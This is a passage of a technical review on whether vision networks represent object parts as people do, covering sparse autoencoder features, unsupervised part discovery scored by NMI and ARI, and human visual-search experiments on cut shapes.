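The method assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this hypothesis as three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two directions are almost at right angles, and only a few are active at once. Nothing in the training favours human parts, so any match with them has to come from the activations.

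### What people see in the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, examined features at every depth of three vision transformers: one trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, where each image patch has a vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. They used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

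They first compared features with single neurons. For each layer, they rated whether each of 640 displays of strongly activating images and patches had a clear meaning, without knowing whether the display came from a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearly easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

The researchers then annotated 200 features in each layer of each model, about 6,600 in total. In the early layers, most features responded to patterns within a single patch, such as colours and lines. One responded to L-shaped corners but missed them when the patch grid cut through them. In later layers, more features responded to objects and their parts. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal, although the foreheads look quite different. People also treat the forehead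 as a part, but PartImageNet's labels could not reveal this match because they include the forehead under "head".

Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in the early or late layers. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which people can understand with some effort but which are not parts of objects.

Kim and colleagues do not report how many features correspond to parts. They sorted the features into 11 categories, one of which, "object", includes the sky, the ground, dogs and dogs' noses. The annotators also labeled features from their strongest responses, so the forehead feature may miss many foreheads, as AlexNet's butterfly unit missed some monarchs.

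### How features combine into an answer

Kim and colleagues also traced how features in one layer contribute to those in the next. They estimated how much an earlier feature affects a class score through a later one by multiplying three numbers: how far the earlier feature's activation is from its median, how strongly the later feature changes with the earlier one, and how strongly the class score changes with the later feature. They started from the most important features in the last layer and worked backwards, keeping the most important ones in each layer. This produced a circuit, a small network of features that accounts for most of the model's answer.

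The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contained features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes in layer 6 and for round fruits in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. In another circuit, features for lines fed into features for curves, much as they do in InceptionV1.

The network's response to a photograph of a freight car gives more direct evidence about parts. Its freight car feature received input from features for wheels, containers and graffiti, so the network used at least one part, the wheel, along with graffiti, which is not a part but often appears on freight cars. Suppressing misleading features such as graffiti made the network rely on them less, with almost no loss of accuracy.

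Circuits made of features also reproduced the networks' answers better than circuits made of neurons. When the researchers kept only the circuit and averaged over circuits of different sizes, feature circuits preserved 94% of the class score in the supervised network, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, compared with 61%, 43% and 32% for neuron circuits. Because these circuits average each feature over all the patches in an image, they can show that wheels contributed to the answer "freight car", but not whether the wheels' position underneath mattered.

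### One attribute, several features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, started from human labels and looked for matching features. CUB has labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a particular part, as well as points for bird parts. The researchers trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, using one vector per image instead of one per patch.

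For each attribute, the researchers looked for the feature that was active in the same images that had the attribute. They measured the match with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute in which the feature is active.

A single feature may match an attribute poorly even if the dictionary represents the attribute well. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs show a striped belly. The stripe feature is active in 50 photographs, including all 20, so its F1 is 0.57. The belly feature is active in 60, also including all 20, so its F1 is 0.50. Both are active in only 30 photographs: the 20 with striped bellies and 10 with a plain belly and stripes elsewhere. Requiring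 both features would raise the F1 to 0.80.

To allow for splitting, the researchers also matched each attribute with a coalition of up to three features. They picked the best feature, set aside the images with the attribute that it covered, and picked the next feature to match those that remained. They stopped when the F1 score no longer improved. Coalitions consistently matched the attributes better than single features did.

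However, the procedure counts an attribute as present if any feature in the coalition is active. This works when each feature covers some of the cases. If one feature responded to 12 of the 20 striped bellies and another to the other 8, with no false alarms, their separate F1 scores would be 0.75 and 0.57, and their joint score would be 1. It does not work for the researchers' example, because "stripes or belly" covers 80 of the photographs above, including the 20 striped bellies, and so has an F1 of only 0.40. The coalition scores may therefore understate how well the features represent attributes that combine a part with a pattern.

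A simple classifier trained with labels on the same image vectors matched the attributes much better than any of the SAEs did. The vectors therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in one feature or a small group of features.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute without representing it. If most of the birds with striped bellies in the photographs belong to one species, a feature for that species will match "striped belly" well. To tell these cases apart, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and the background stay the same. A classifier checked the edits first, and then people did.

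The test uses the features already matched to each attribute. A pair scores +1 if the features for the added attribute switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. The researchers averaged these scores over all pairs and subtracted the same average for the attribute the edit removed. Features that always responded correctly would score 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as they should. Some popular measures of feature interpretability barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

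The dictionaries ranged from 128 to 4,096 features. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For two other types of SAE trained on the birds, the match and the response rose and fell together. On everyday scenes, where the edit removed one kind of object, larger dictionaries matched the labels better for all four types of SAE, but for three of them the response declined at the largest sizes.

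A larger dictionary might match attributes better but respond worse to edited pictures for several reasons. It offers more candidate features, so more of them match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, and the match still improved in the cases above. A larger dictionary also has room for narrower features, such as one for the striped bellies of a single species. Together, such features can cover the original photographs well, but an edited picture of another species may activate none of them. The study did not test these explanations separately.

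### Fish parts and aircraft parts

Whole-image vectors cannot show where a feature is active. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) instead used vectors for individual image patches from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 56,300 photographs of fish, without part labels. They then took about 4,600 other photographs in which annotators had outlined ten body parts, such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. For each part, they picked the feature that best predicted which patches showed it.

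They used a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations from the first few features alone, then from a longer list, and so on. This pushes general features to the front of the dictionary and is meant to reduce splitting. They also tested the method on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes labeled with 150 classes, mostly whole objects and surfaces. There they compared it with a plain SAE and two older methods, k-means (which sorts patches into clusters) and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions in which activations vary most).

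| Images and method | Mean average precision | Precision of the 16 strongest patches | Classes or parts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, k-means | 3.1 | 79.5 | 2.6 |
| Scenes, PCA | 9.3 | 61.2 | 7.9 |
| Scenes, plain SAE | 31.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| Scenes, Matryoshka SAE | 31.9 | 80.8 | 45.0 |
| Fish, Matryoshka SAE | 61.0 | 93.1 | 90.0 |

Scores are percentages. A class or part counts as found if its best feature has an average precision of at least 30%. Nine of the ten fish parts met this standard. The 16 strongest patches for k-means were almost as accurate as those for the Matryoshka SAE, but its average precision over all patches was only about a tenth of the SAE's.

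AlexNet's filters reached the same threshold for only 34 of 105 parts. The two results are not directly comparable, because one study scored boxes and the other scored patches. The fish photographs also varied much less than PASCAL-Part's, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the fish study is good evidence that a modern self-supervised network can detect parts without training on part labels. The features detected common parts better than rare ones, so a part that covers few patches may be missing from a dictionary even if the network represents it.

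The features matched parts less closely in a study of aircraft. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last stage of a convolutional network that sorts aircraft into 70 families. Among the 100 features with the highest activations, Sharma chose eight that seemed to show recognisable structures, including landing gear, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight responded to only one part. One landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and all of its 50 strongest patches came from Boeing 737s.

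Aircraft windows are an example of splitting. One feature responded mainly to the windows of business jets, and 90% of the patches that activated it most strongly came from Gulfstreams. Another responded to the windows of airliners, mostly Boeing 737s. A person would call both "windows". But the network was trained to tell aircraft families apart, and a feature for one family's windows is more useful for that than a feature for windows in general.

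Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the network's answer in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Suppressing the feature itself never changed the answer. Blurring is the stronger intervention because it removes everything in up to nine of the 49 positions in the network's final map. Still, the results suggest that the network has other evidence in the same places and does not depend on any one of these features.

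### Features that match no part

*Into the Rabbit Hull* studied SAE features for more than just parts. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, allowing about eight active features for each patch. To find the features that matter for a task, they multiplied each feature's average activation by its weight in a linear model that performs the task from DINOv2's activations.

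The most important features for classification included objects and parts, but also a kind that the researchers call "Elsewhere". An Elsewhere feature for rabbits is active across much of the image except on the rabbit. Unlike a background detector, it switches off if the rabbit is removed from the picture, so it means roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". Such features were among the three most important for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats.

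An "Elsewhere" feature matches no region that people would call a part. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, it is active on patches of grass because attention has brought information about the rabbit there from other patches. Someone who saw only a map of the feature's activity would wrongly conclude that the network recognises rabbits by the grass.

The 50 most important features for dividing an image into objects all followed borders, such as the edges of animals' ears, towers and sea urchin spines. These features help separate an object from its surroundings, but a horse's outline does not show where its head ends and its neck begins, because that boundary lies inside the outline. The most important features for judging depth responded to converging lines, shadows and changes in the amount of fine detail.

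Other features did not represent anything at a particular place in the scene. DINOv2 has a few extra vectors, called registers, that do not belong to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only on registers, and some of these responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. Three features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

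The study also found signs that the assumption behind SAEs is only partly right. Many pairs of directions were far from perpendicular, and some were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Fel and colleagues suggest that a patch's vector may instead combine positions within several groups of examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures.

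### Parts as positions within a larger feature

A single direction cannot fully capture a concept that varies in several ways. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore replaces single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together. The method keeps the k most active blocks and lets the activations inside each one vary freely. A block's overall strength shows whether its concept is present, and the mix of activations inside it shows which version is present.

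Blocks in DINOv3 could use up to 16 dimensions, but the average block used only about three. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the shortest description of the activations, shorter than an ordinary SAE's at the same accuracy.

In the paper's main example, an ordinary SAE has one feature for a rabbit's ears and another for its face. The block for the face contains more detail, with the eyes and nose in different regions. A companion article, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), describes a block that covers hands holding an object and runs smoothly from the wrist to the fingertips. In a video of a wolf, positions within blocks followed the tail, ears, face and legs.

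An SAE can introduce boundaries that are absent from the network's own representation. Suppose that a block has two dimensions, with patches on the wrist near (1, 0), patches on the fingertips near (0, 1) and patches on the rest of the hand along a smooth curve between them. The network then represents how far along the hand a patch is, without any sharp division. An SAE with k = 1 and one feature at each end would still divide the hand in two, because it would switch from one feature to the other halfway along the curve. A third feature in the middle would replace this boundary with two. It would be a mistake to compare any of these boundaries with human ones as if they belonged to the network.

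The evidence that this happens with real parts is still limited. A block with three dimensions could contain three separate features, such as one each for eyes, noses and mouths, that are active on different patches. The average number of dimensions cannot rule this out. Goodfire's researchers also tested their method on artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE, but the data exactly matched the assumption behind the blocks' design.

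The evidence for continuity is stronger for curves in InceptionV1, because researchers can generate curves at every angle. Single neurons and SAE features each responded to a narrow range of angles, while one block covered the full circle as a continuous loop. The seemingly separate curve detectors therefore each covered part of one continuous property. For animals and hands, the evidence consists mostly of selected pictures.

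### What a wing feature is evidence of

Suppose an SAE trained on a vision transformer has a feature that is active on birds' wings and almost nowhere else. If the feature passes a test on all the patches in new images, as most of the fish features did to some degree, then the network's activations distinguish wings from other things. This does not show that the network divides birds into wings, heads, bodies and tails. The same dictionary may also have features for the outlines of birds, for the space around them and for the left side of any object, which Kim and colleagues found in layer 3 of the supervised network.

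Studies that start from human labels cannot show how common these other features are. Stevens and colleagues picked the best feature for each of ten fish parts, so their scores leave out at least 16,374 of the 16,384 features. None of these SAE studies gives a figure like the 7% that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found for AlexNet's filters.

Such a figure would also depend on the SAE's dictionary size, the number of features that may be active at once, and the choice between directions and blocks. The same activations might yield one wing feature, several for the wings of different birds, or a single block for birds in which wings occupy one region. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs also find different features from one training run to the next. To make the results more stable, they restricted each direction to a weighted average of real activations. A missing wing feature is therefore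 weak evidence that a network does not represent wings, and finding five wing features does not show that it distinguishes five kinds of wing.

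## Grouping image patches into parts and scoring them against human labels

A search for features that match human labels can miss everything that doesn't match. Part discovery instead divides whole objects into regions that recur across images, without using human part labels. Every patch on a horse, for example, has to belong to some group. Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to score the result, and groups that match no human part lower the score.

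The simplest method needs no training beyond the network's own. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, applied it to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They ran each image through the frozen network, took one vector for each patch and pooled the patches from all the images. They then grouped the patches with k-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches and repeats. They used DINO's attention map, which tends to highlight the main object, to identify the background groups. Finally, they ran k-means again to divide the remaining patches into K groups, and treated each group as a part.

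Because all the images share the same centres, one group can cover the ears of a cat in one photograph and the ears of a tiger in the next. With K = 10 on 1,500 photographs of animal faces, the method assigned ears, foreheads and whiskers to consistent groups across species. It also worked on as few as two images, and matched the tires, spokes and saddle of a bicycle with those of a unicycle.

These groups depend on how the network was trained. Amir and colleagues compared DINO with a transformer of the same design, trained on the same images with class labels. They plotted the patches from 50 photographs of five kinds of animal so that patches with similar vectors lay close together. DINO's patches mostly sat near the same body part of other animals, while the supervised network's patches sat near other patches of the same animal. A plot of 50 photographs is modest evidence, but it fits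 with the fact that training on class labels rewards telling kinds of animal apart.

### Two scores of agreement

Earlier work tested discovered parts by using their centres to predict the positions of labelled points, such as a bird's beak. Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, showed that this is a poor test, because the position of a single labelled point predicted the others better than the parts from any previous unsupervised model did. They proposed two scores that compare the discovered parts directly with the human labels, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalized mutual information (NMI).

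ARI counts pairs of patches. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number that share a human part, B the number that share a group, and S the number that share both. By chance, S would be about E = AB/N. Then

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

NMI measures how much a patch's group reveals about its human part. If p is the share of patches in each part, the uncertainty about the part is H(part) = −Σ p log₂ p, and H(group) has the same form. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the group reduces the uncertainty about the part. Then

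NMI = 2I / (H(part) + H(group))

Suppose an object has six patches and two human parts, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of patches, 6 share a part. The grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} puts three pairs together, and two of these share a part. So E = 6 × 3/15 = 1.2 and ARI = (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2) = 0.24. For NMI, the uncertainty about the part is 1 bit. The groups {1, 2} and {5, 6} remove it and {3, 4} does not reduce it, so I = 0.67. Since H(group) = 1.58, NMI = 1.33/2.58 = 0.52.

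| Grouping | How it differs from the human parts | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} | divides one part further | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | one group crosses the boundary | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| six groups of one patch | divides everything | 0 | 0.56 |
| one group of six patches | divides nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are much higher for the finer division that stays within the boundary than for the division that crosses it. But the finer division still scores below a perfect match, even though people may also separate the ears from the head. Very small groups also inflate NMI. Putting each of the six patches in its own group scores slightly higher on NMI than the grouping with one crossed boundary, but scores zero on ARI.

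Researchers compute the scores over all the images together, so a method that divides every bird correctly but swaps the labels of head and tail from one photograph to the next would score badly. The scores measure both how well a method divides each object and whether it gives the same part the same label across objects.

The background can raise both scores a great deal. Suppose that 18 background patches surround the six patches of the object, and that a method separates object from background perfectly but doesn't divide the object at all. Its ARI is 0.93 and its NMI is 0.87. The same thing happens with real data. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment*, scored several methods on photographs of clothed people, with and without the background. The method of Choudhury and colleagues had an ARI of 90.6 with the background and 46.6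 without it, and Xia and colleagues' own method had 79.3 and 26.0. (Papers in this field multiply both scores by 100, as do the figures from here on.)

### Boundaries that run through a patch

A patch on the line between a bird's head and body contains pixels from both. Choudhury and colleagues had noticed a related problem in a convolutional network. When the image area feeding into a feature covered two parts, clustering sometimes picked out the edges of regions instead of the parts.

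Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, measured the effect in DINO's features. They measured the distance from each of 26,459 object patches in PartImageNet to the nearest labelled part boundary. For each part, they also averaged the vectors of patches that lay almost entirely within it, then compared every patch's vector with these averages. Closer to a boundary, a patch's similarity was spread more evenly over several parts, and the best match had a smaller lead over the second best. Both correlations with distance were moderate, at −0.38 for evenness and 0.36 for the lead. Of the patches, 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part.

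Rawlekar and colleagues conclude that a patch containing pixels from more than one part gets a feature vector that mixes those parts. This is plausible, but the correlations don't rule out other causes. Attention also moves information between patches, so a patch near the boundary could have a mixed vector even if all its pixels come from one part. People may also see a region such as the neck as intermediate between head and body.

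The researchers' method, Part-DINO, sharpens the boundaries by taking them from the image itself. It first uses the segmentation model SAM 3 to separate the object from the background. It then measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and treats this as height in a landscape. Regions grow outward from the low points until they meet along the ridges. Part-DINO then averages DINOv2's vectors within each region and clusters the regions instead of the patches.

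On the CUB birds with K = 16, this scored 65.5 NMI and 46.0 ARI, compared with 56.9 and 35.1 for clustering patches inside the same kind of mask. Regions drawn from changes in DINOv2's own features scored only 56.4 and 39.0. Part-DINO used about 500 regions per bird. If a bird fills a fifth of the image, each region covers about 80 pixels, less than half of a patch, so part of the gain might come from finer resolution alone. But 500 regions from SLIC, a standard method that favours compact regions of similar colour, scored 60.8 and 38.6, so following the contrast in the image does help.

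These scores are weak evidence that the boundaries moved closer to human ones, because moving a boundary changes the score only if the boundary crosses one of CUB's 15 points. PartImageNet's masks cover every pixel and give a better test, but the results were mixed. On one version of the data with K = 50, ARI rose from 60.0 to 65.4, but NMI fell from 40.4 to 30.1. On a larger version, both scores rose.

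Patches that contain more than one part also explain only some of the disagreement with human labels. On average, 95.2% of a patch's foreground pixels belonged to its main part, so assigning every patch to its main part would misplace about 4.8% of the object's pixels. For an object with two equal parts, this would still give an ARI of about 82 and an NMI of about 72. Clustering DINOv2's patches on PartImageNet gives an NMI of at most about half that, even though the background raises the score. Most of the shortfall must come from grouping the patches differently from people.

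Part-DINO's boundaries also come from the image rather than from DINOv2, so they cannot show where DINOv2 divides an object. They do show that simple contrast contains much of the information about boundaries. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that shadows create false edges and that two parts of the same colour may have no edge between them.

### Why faces fail

Plain clustering fails almost completely on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs with five labelled points at the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. With K = 4, Xia and colleagues reported an NMI of 1.4 and an ARI of 0.01. The older test based on predicting these points barely reflected this failure, and ranked clustering above several methods that did divide the face.

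Xia and colleagues give two reasons. First, DINO's attention tends to treat the face as background and pick out the clothes, so the face may be gone before the second round of clustering. Second, DINO's vectors for different places on a face are very similar. They suggest that the vectors are similar because ImageNet shows faces as parts of people and not as separate objects. If so, DINO divides a person into parts but, unlike people, does not divide those parts much further.

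Results from their own method support this explanation. When they set it to find eight parts, the version that used DINO's features made the hair and neck into parts instead of dividing the face further. A version trained only on face photographs, without DINO, divided the face more finely and had a higher NMI (62.9 compared with 58.4).

Patches that k-means groups together may still have different vectors, because k-means follows the largest differences between patches and can miss smaller ones. Fel and colleagues' block for rabbits' faces in DINOv3 has the eyes and nose in different regions, which suggests that at least some newer models do represent differences within a face.

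Part-DINO reached an NMI of 45.1 and an ARI of 32.2 on CelebA with K = 4. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better boundaries. Rawlekar and colleagues compared Part-DINO with clustering inside a foreground mask, but the scores they list for that method at K = 4 and K = 8 match, to the second decimal, the scores Xia and colleagues had published for clustering without a mask. A good mask alone might have solved much of the problem by keeping the face from counting as background.

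### Training a method to find parts

Other methods train additional layers on top of DINOv2 and constrain what a part can be. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) uses class labels for whole images, such as the species of a bird. It learns one vector for each part and one for the background, and assigns each patch to the nearest vector. It then averages the patches of each part and predicts the species from these averages.

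Training on class labels alone would favour any regions that help identify a species, so the training also penalises divisions that are unlikely to be parts. Each part has to appear somewhere in every batch of images, and the background has to appear in every image, preferably near the edge. Each patch should belong clearly to one part, and different parts should have different vectors. If the researchers shift, rotate or resize an image, the parts should change in the same way.

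Another constraint, called total variation, penalises scattered parts by adding up the changes in a part's map between neighbouring patches. In a row of eight patches, the map changes twice if the part covers the third to the sixth, and seven times if it covers every second patch. Earlier methods required each part to be small and compact, which suits a beak but not a snake's body or an open wing.

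*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MPAE, a method that uses no labels. MPAE hides 90% of an image's patches and tries to restore them. It summarises each part of the image in one vector and fills each hidden patch with the vector of the part it seems to belong to, based on DINOv2's features. A decoder then rebuilds the image from these vectors and the few visible patches. Restoration works best when patches that share a vector look alike, so the training pushes the parts to follow visible shapes. MPAE also uses total variation and several of PDiscoFormer's other constraints, but it allows parts to be absent from an image, such as a tail in an image of a car.

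| Method | Labels used in training | CUB, K = 16: NMI | CUB, K = 16: ARI | PartImageNet, K = 50: NMI | PartImageNet, K = 50: ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, as first published | none | 50.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 16.5 |
| Clustering inside a SAM 3 mask | none | 56.9 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Part-DINO | none | 65.5 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 65.4 |
| PDiscoFormer, DINOv2 frozen | class | 69.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 | 57.9 |
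| PDiscoFormer, DINOv2 partly retrained | class | 73.4 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 62.2 |
| MPAE, DINOv2 frozen | none | 79.0 | 66.6 | 53.7 | 74.2 |

The label column does not count any labels used to train DINOv2 and SAM 3. The second row also shows that the PartImageNet score depends heavily on finding the object. The ARI of clustering rose from 16.5 to 60.0 with a mask, although the newer test also used a later version of DINO, which may account for some of the difference. The gain was much smaller on CUB, where all the labelled points lie on the bird.

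### What the features contain and what the constraints add

The same constraints work much better with features from some networks than from others. Aniraj and colleagues applied theirs to a ResNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. On CUB with K = 16, it had an NMI of 35.6 and an ARI of 17.6, compared with 69.5 and 50.0 for a frozen DINOv2. The networks differ in both design and training, so this comparison does not show which difference is responsible. MPAE's designers compared several transformers on the larger version of PartImageNet with K = 50. The NMI was 55.1 with DINOv2, 33.2 with CLIP and 17.2 with the original SAM, whose training concentrates on object outlines.

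The constraints matter as well. The last five rows of the table all use DINOv2's features, but on CUB the methods with trained constraints score higher than clustering or Part-DINO. Removing a single constraint can undo most of the gain. Without the requirement that parts move with the image, PDiscoFormer's scores on CUB fell from 73.4 and 55.8 to 56.9 and 30.6, which is no better than clustering inside a mask. Without total variation, MPAE's ARI on PartImageNet fell from 73.5 to 4.1.

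Strong constraints can make up for weaker features. PDiscoNet, an earlier method that requires compact parts, reached an NMI of 56.9 and an ARI of 38.1 on CUB with a ResNet, about the same as clustering DINOv2's patches. It used species labels and retrained the whole network. A good score for a trained method therefore doesn't show that the original network was already organised by parts.

However, none of the constraints specifies where a wing ends, so that information has to come from the features, the pixels or the class labels. MPAE uses no class labels and keeps DINOv2 frozen, so its results are good evidence that DINOv2's features distinguish bird parts well enough for another system to find them. Clustering is better evidence about how DINOv2 itself groups patches, because it adds less to the features. That grouping partly matches the human one on birds and hardly matches it at all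 on faces.

The constraints also affect which regions count as parts. MPAE's training requires every part to appear at least once in each small group of images. When the researchers increased the group size from 8 to 32 for faces and left DINOv2 unchanged, the method treated sunglasses and hands as parts instead of dividing the face as intended, and NMI fell from 59.6 to 25.5.

### What the scores can show

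The experimenter chooses the number of groups, K, which limits the score. CUB's 15 points can each count as a separate part. If all of them were visible equally often, the highest possible NMI and ARI would be about 67 and 35 with four groups and about 86 and 65 with eight, while 16 groups would allow a perfect score. MPAE's ARI on CUB is 33.7 with K = 4, close to the limit, and 66.6 with K = 16, well below it.

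A small K can also merge parts that people treat as separate. With K = 4, PDiscoFormer put birds' beaks and legs in one part. With K = 16, it separated them and even distinguished parts of the wing. But on PartImageNet, it used about the same number of parts for each broad kind of object, whatever the value of K. This suggests that the number of parts in use doesn't depend only on the experimenter's choice of K.

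Each set of labels also fixes one level of detail, so on PartImageNet a method loses points if it separates a dog's snout and ears from the rest of the head. Removing MPAE's constraint that keeps different parts distinct raised its scores on PartImageNet. With K = 8, NMI rose from 33.5 to 55.7 and ARI from 65.1 to 76.5. The MPAE paper treats this result as a failure, because without the constraint the method sometimes marked the whole object as one part. With K = 50, it found an average of 3.9 parts per image without the constraint and 9.3 with it. But 3.9 is close to the number of labels that PartImageNet has for most animals. The scores may have risen because the background dominated them, because the coarser parts matched coarser labels, or both.

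A model can also score well overall but match particular parts poorly. PDiscoFormer with a frozen DINOv2 and K = 8 had an ARI of 55.7 on PartImageNet. Yet in the examples Aniraj and colleagues show, one of its parts covers the snout of a dog or leopard but the whole face of a bear or alligator, so no single part name fits all four animals.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because the scores reported for the same method can vary by several points. Amir and colleagues reported an NMI of 38.9 and an ARI of 16.1 for their method on CUB with K = 4, but later papers list 31.2 and 11.2 for the same method and K.

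### How well two people would score

None of these studies reports the NMI or ARI that a second person would get against the labels, so it is hard to tell whether an ARI of 67 is far below human agreement or close to it. PartImageNet's finished labels cannot provide this human baseline, because He and colleagues let annotators working on the same group of categories talk freely to one another.

In related work, two annotators independently drew boxes around faces and hands for *ChildGaze* (2026), a collection of images of children with adults. Their boxes for adults' left and right hands had an average overlap (shared area divided by total area) of 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.66 and 0.69 for children's hands. Two boxes of equal size with an overlap of 0.66 share about 80% of their area. The annotators mostly agreed on whether a hand was there but differed on exactly where it was. Because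 they worked from a fixed list of parts, the figures don't measure disagreement about what the parts are.

That kind of disagreement can be large. In *Semantic Amodal Segmentation* (2015), researchers asked annotators to outline every foreground object and mark only meaningful regions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on the visible regions was 0.76, compared with 0.43 for older outlines made with less specific instructions. The researchers found that the level of detail people chose substantially affected agreement. *PartNet* (2018), a collection of 3D shapes with labeled parts, gave annotators lists of parts drawn up by experts, partly because people divide shapes at different levels of detail and name the parts differently.

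In the six-patch example, two people who agree on the boundary would have an ARI of 71 and an NMI of 81 against each other if one of them divided one side further. MPAE's scores on CUB with K = 16 are only slightly lower, at 66.6 and 79.0. But the example is invented, so it doesn't measure how well people agree about the parts of birds. To measure that, researchers would have to ask two people to divide the same photographs without a shared list of parts, then score one division against the other.

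## Objects cut at natural and unnatural places

NMI and ARI depend on which parts the annotators labelled and how many groups the experimenter allowed. A more direct comparison with people, which needs neither labels nor groups, is to cut the same shape in two ways and measure how much each cut changes the network's activations. A natural cut divides an object where people tend to see one part end and another begin, such as where a horse's leg meets its belly. An unnatural cut runs through the middle of a part. If the network represents the shape through the same parts as people do, the natural cut should change its activations less, because it leaves every part intact.

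### How people search for a cut shape

The human data come from visual search, in which a viewer looks for one odd item among many identical ones and presses a key to report whether it is there. In experiments from 2002, twelve people searched displays of 10 or 20 copies of a simple shape, a bar attached to an oval. The odd item was a copy with a thin gap across it. In one session the gap lay where the bar joins the oval, where the outline has two concave corners, and in the other it lay across the bar. Both gaps had the same length and orientation, and both divided the shape into pieces of the same relative sizes.

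People found either gap quickly, but they took 86 milliseconds longer on average when the cut was natural. The difference was 49 milliseconds for an irregular shape with a smoothly curved outline, so the effect doesn't require sharp corners or pieces with familiar shapes.

The usual explanation is that people already represent the whole shape as a bar and an oval. A natural cut leaves both parts intact, so the cut shape still looks much like the whole ones around it. An unnatural cut breaks the bar, so the shape looks more different. But even when none of the shapes was cut, people took 100 milliseconds longer to decide this if they were looking for a natural cut, although these displays were identical in both sessions. Some of the delay may therefore arise because a boundary that people already see makes it harder to check for a real gap there. On either explanation, people register the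 join between the bar and the oval as a boundary.

Another 12 people searched displays in which every shape had a gap. Each additional bar-and-oval shape added 5.5 milliseconds to the search when they looked for an unnatural cut among natural ones, and 19.3 milliseconds when they looked for a natural cut among unnatural ones. People generally find an item with an extra feature faster than an item that lacks one. This would explain the result if people see two divisions in a shape with an unnatural cut, the gap and the join, but only one in a shape with a natural cut.

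### From search times to distances

A network has no search time, so comparing it with people requires a measure that works for both. People take longer to find a target that resembles the other items, so their search times can be converted into a measure of dissimilarity, or distance. Suppose that a viewer gathers evidence at a rate proportional to the distance d and responds after collecting a fixed amount. The search then takes t = c/d, where c is a constant, so d = c/t. With c = 1, a search of 0.5 seconds corresponds to a distance of 2 and a search of 0.8 seconds to 1.25. A viewer would never find a target identical to the other items, so t would be infinite and d would be zero.

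Real response times also include the time it takes to press a key, which has nothing to do with dissimilarity. One way to remove it is to take the reciprocal of the search slope, which is the extra time for each additional item on the display.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* to test whether networks show a dozen effects known from human and monkey vision. Two of their tests, 11A and 11B, concern object parts.

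### The cut test on VGG-16

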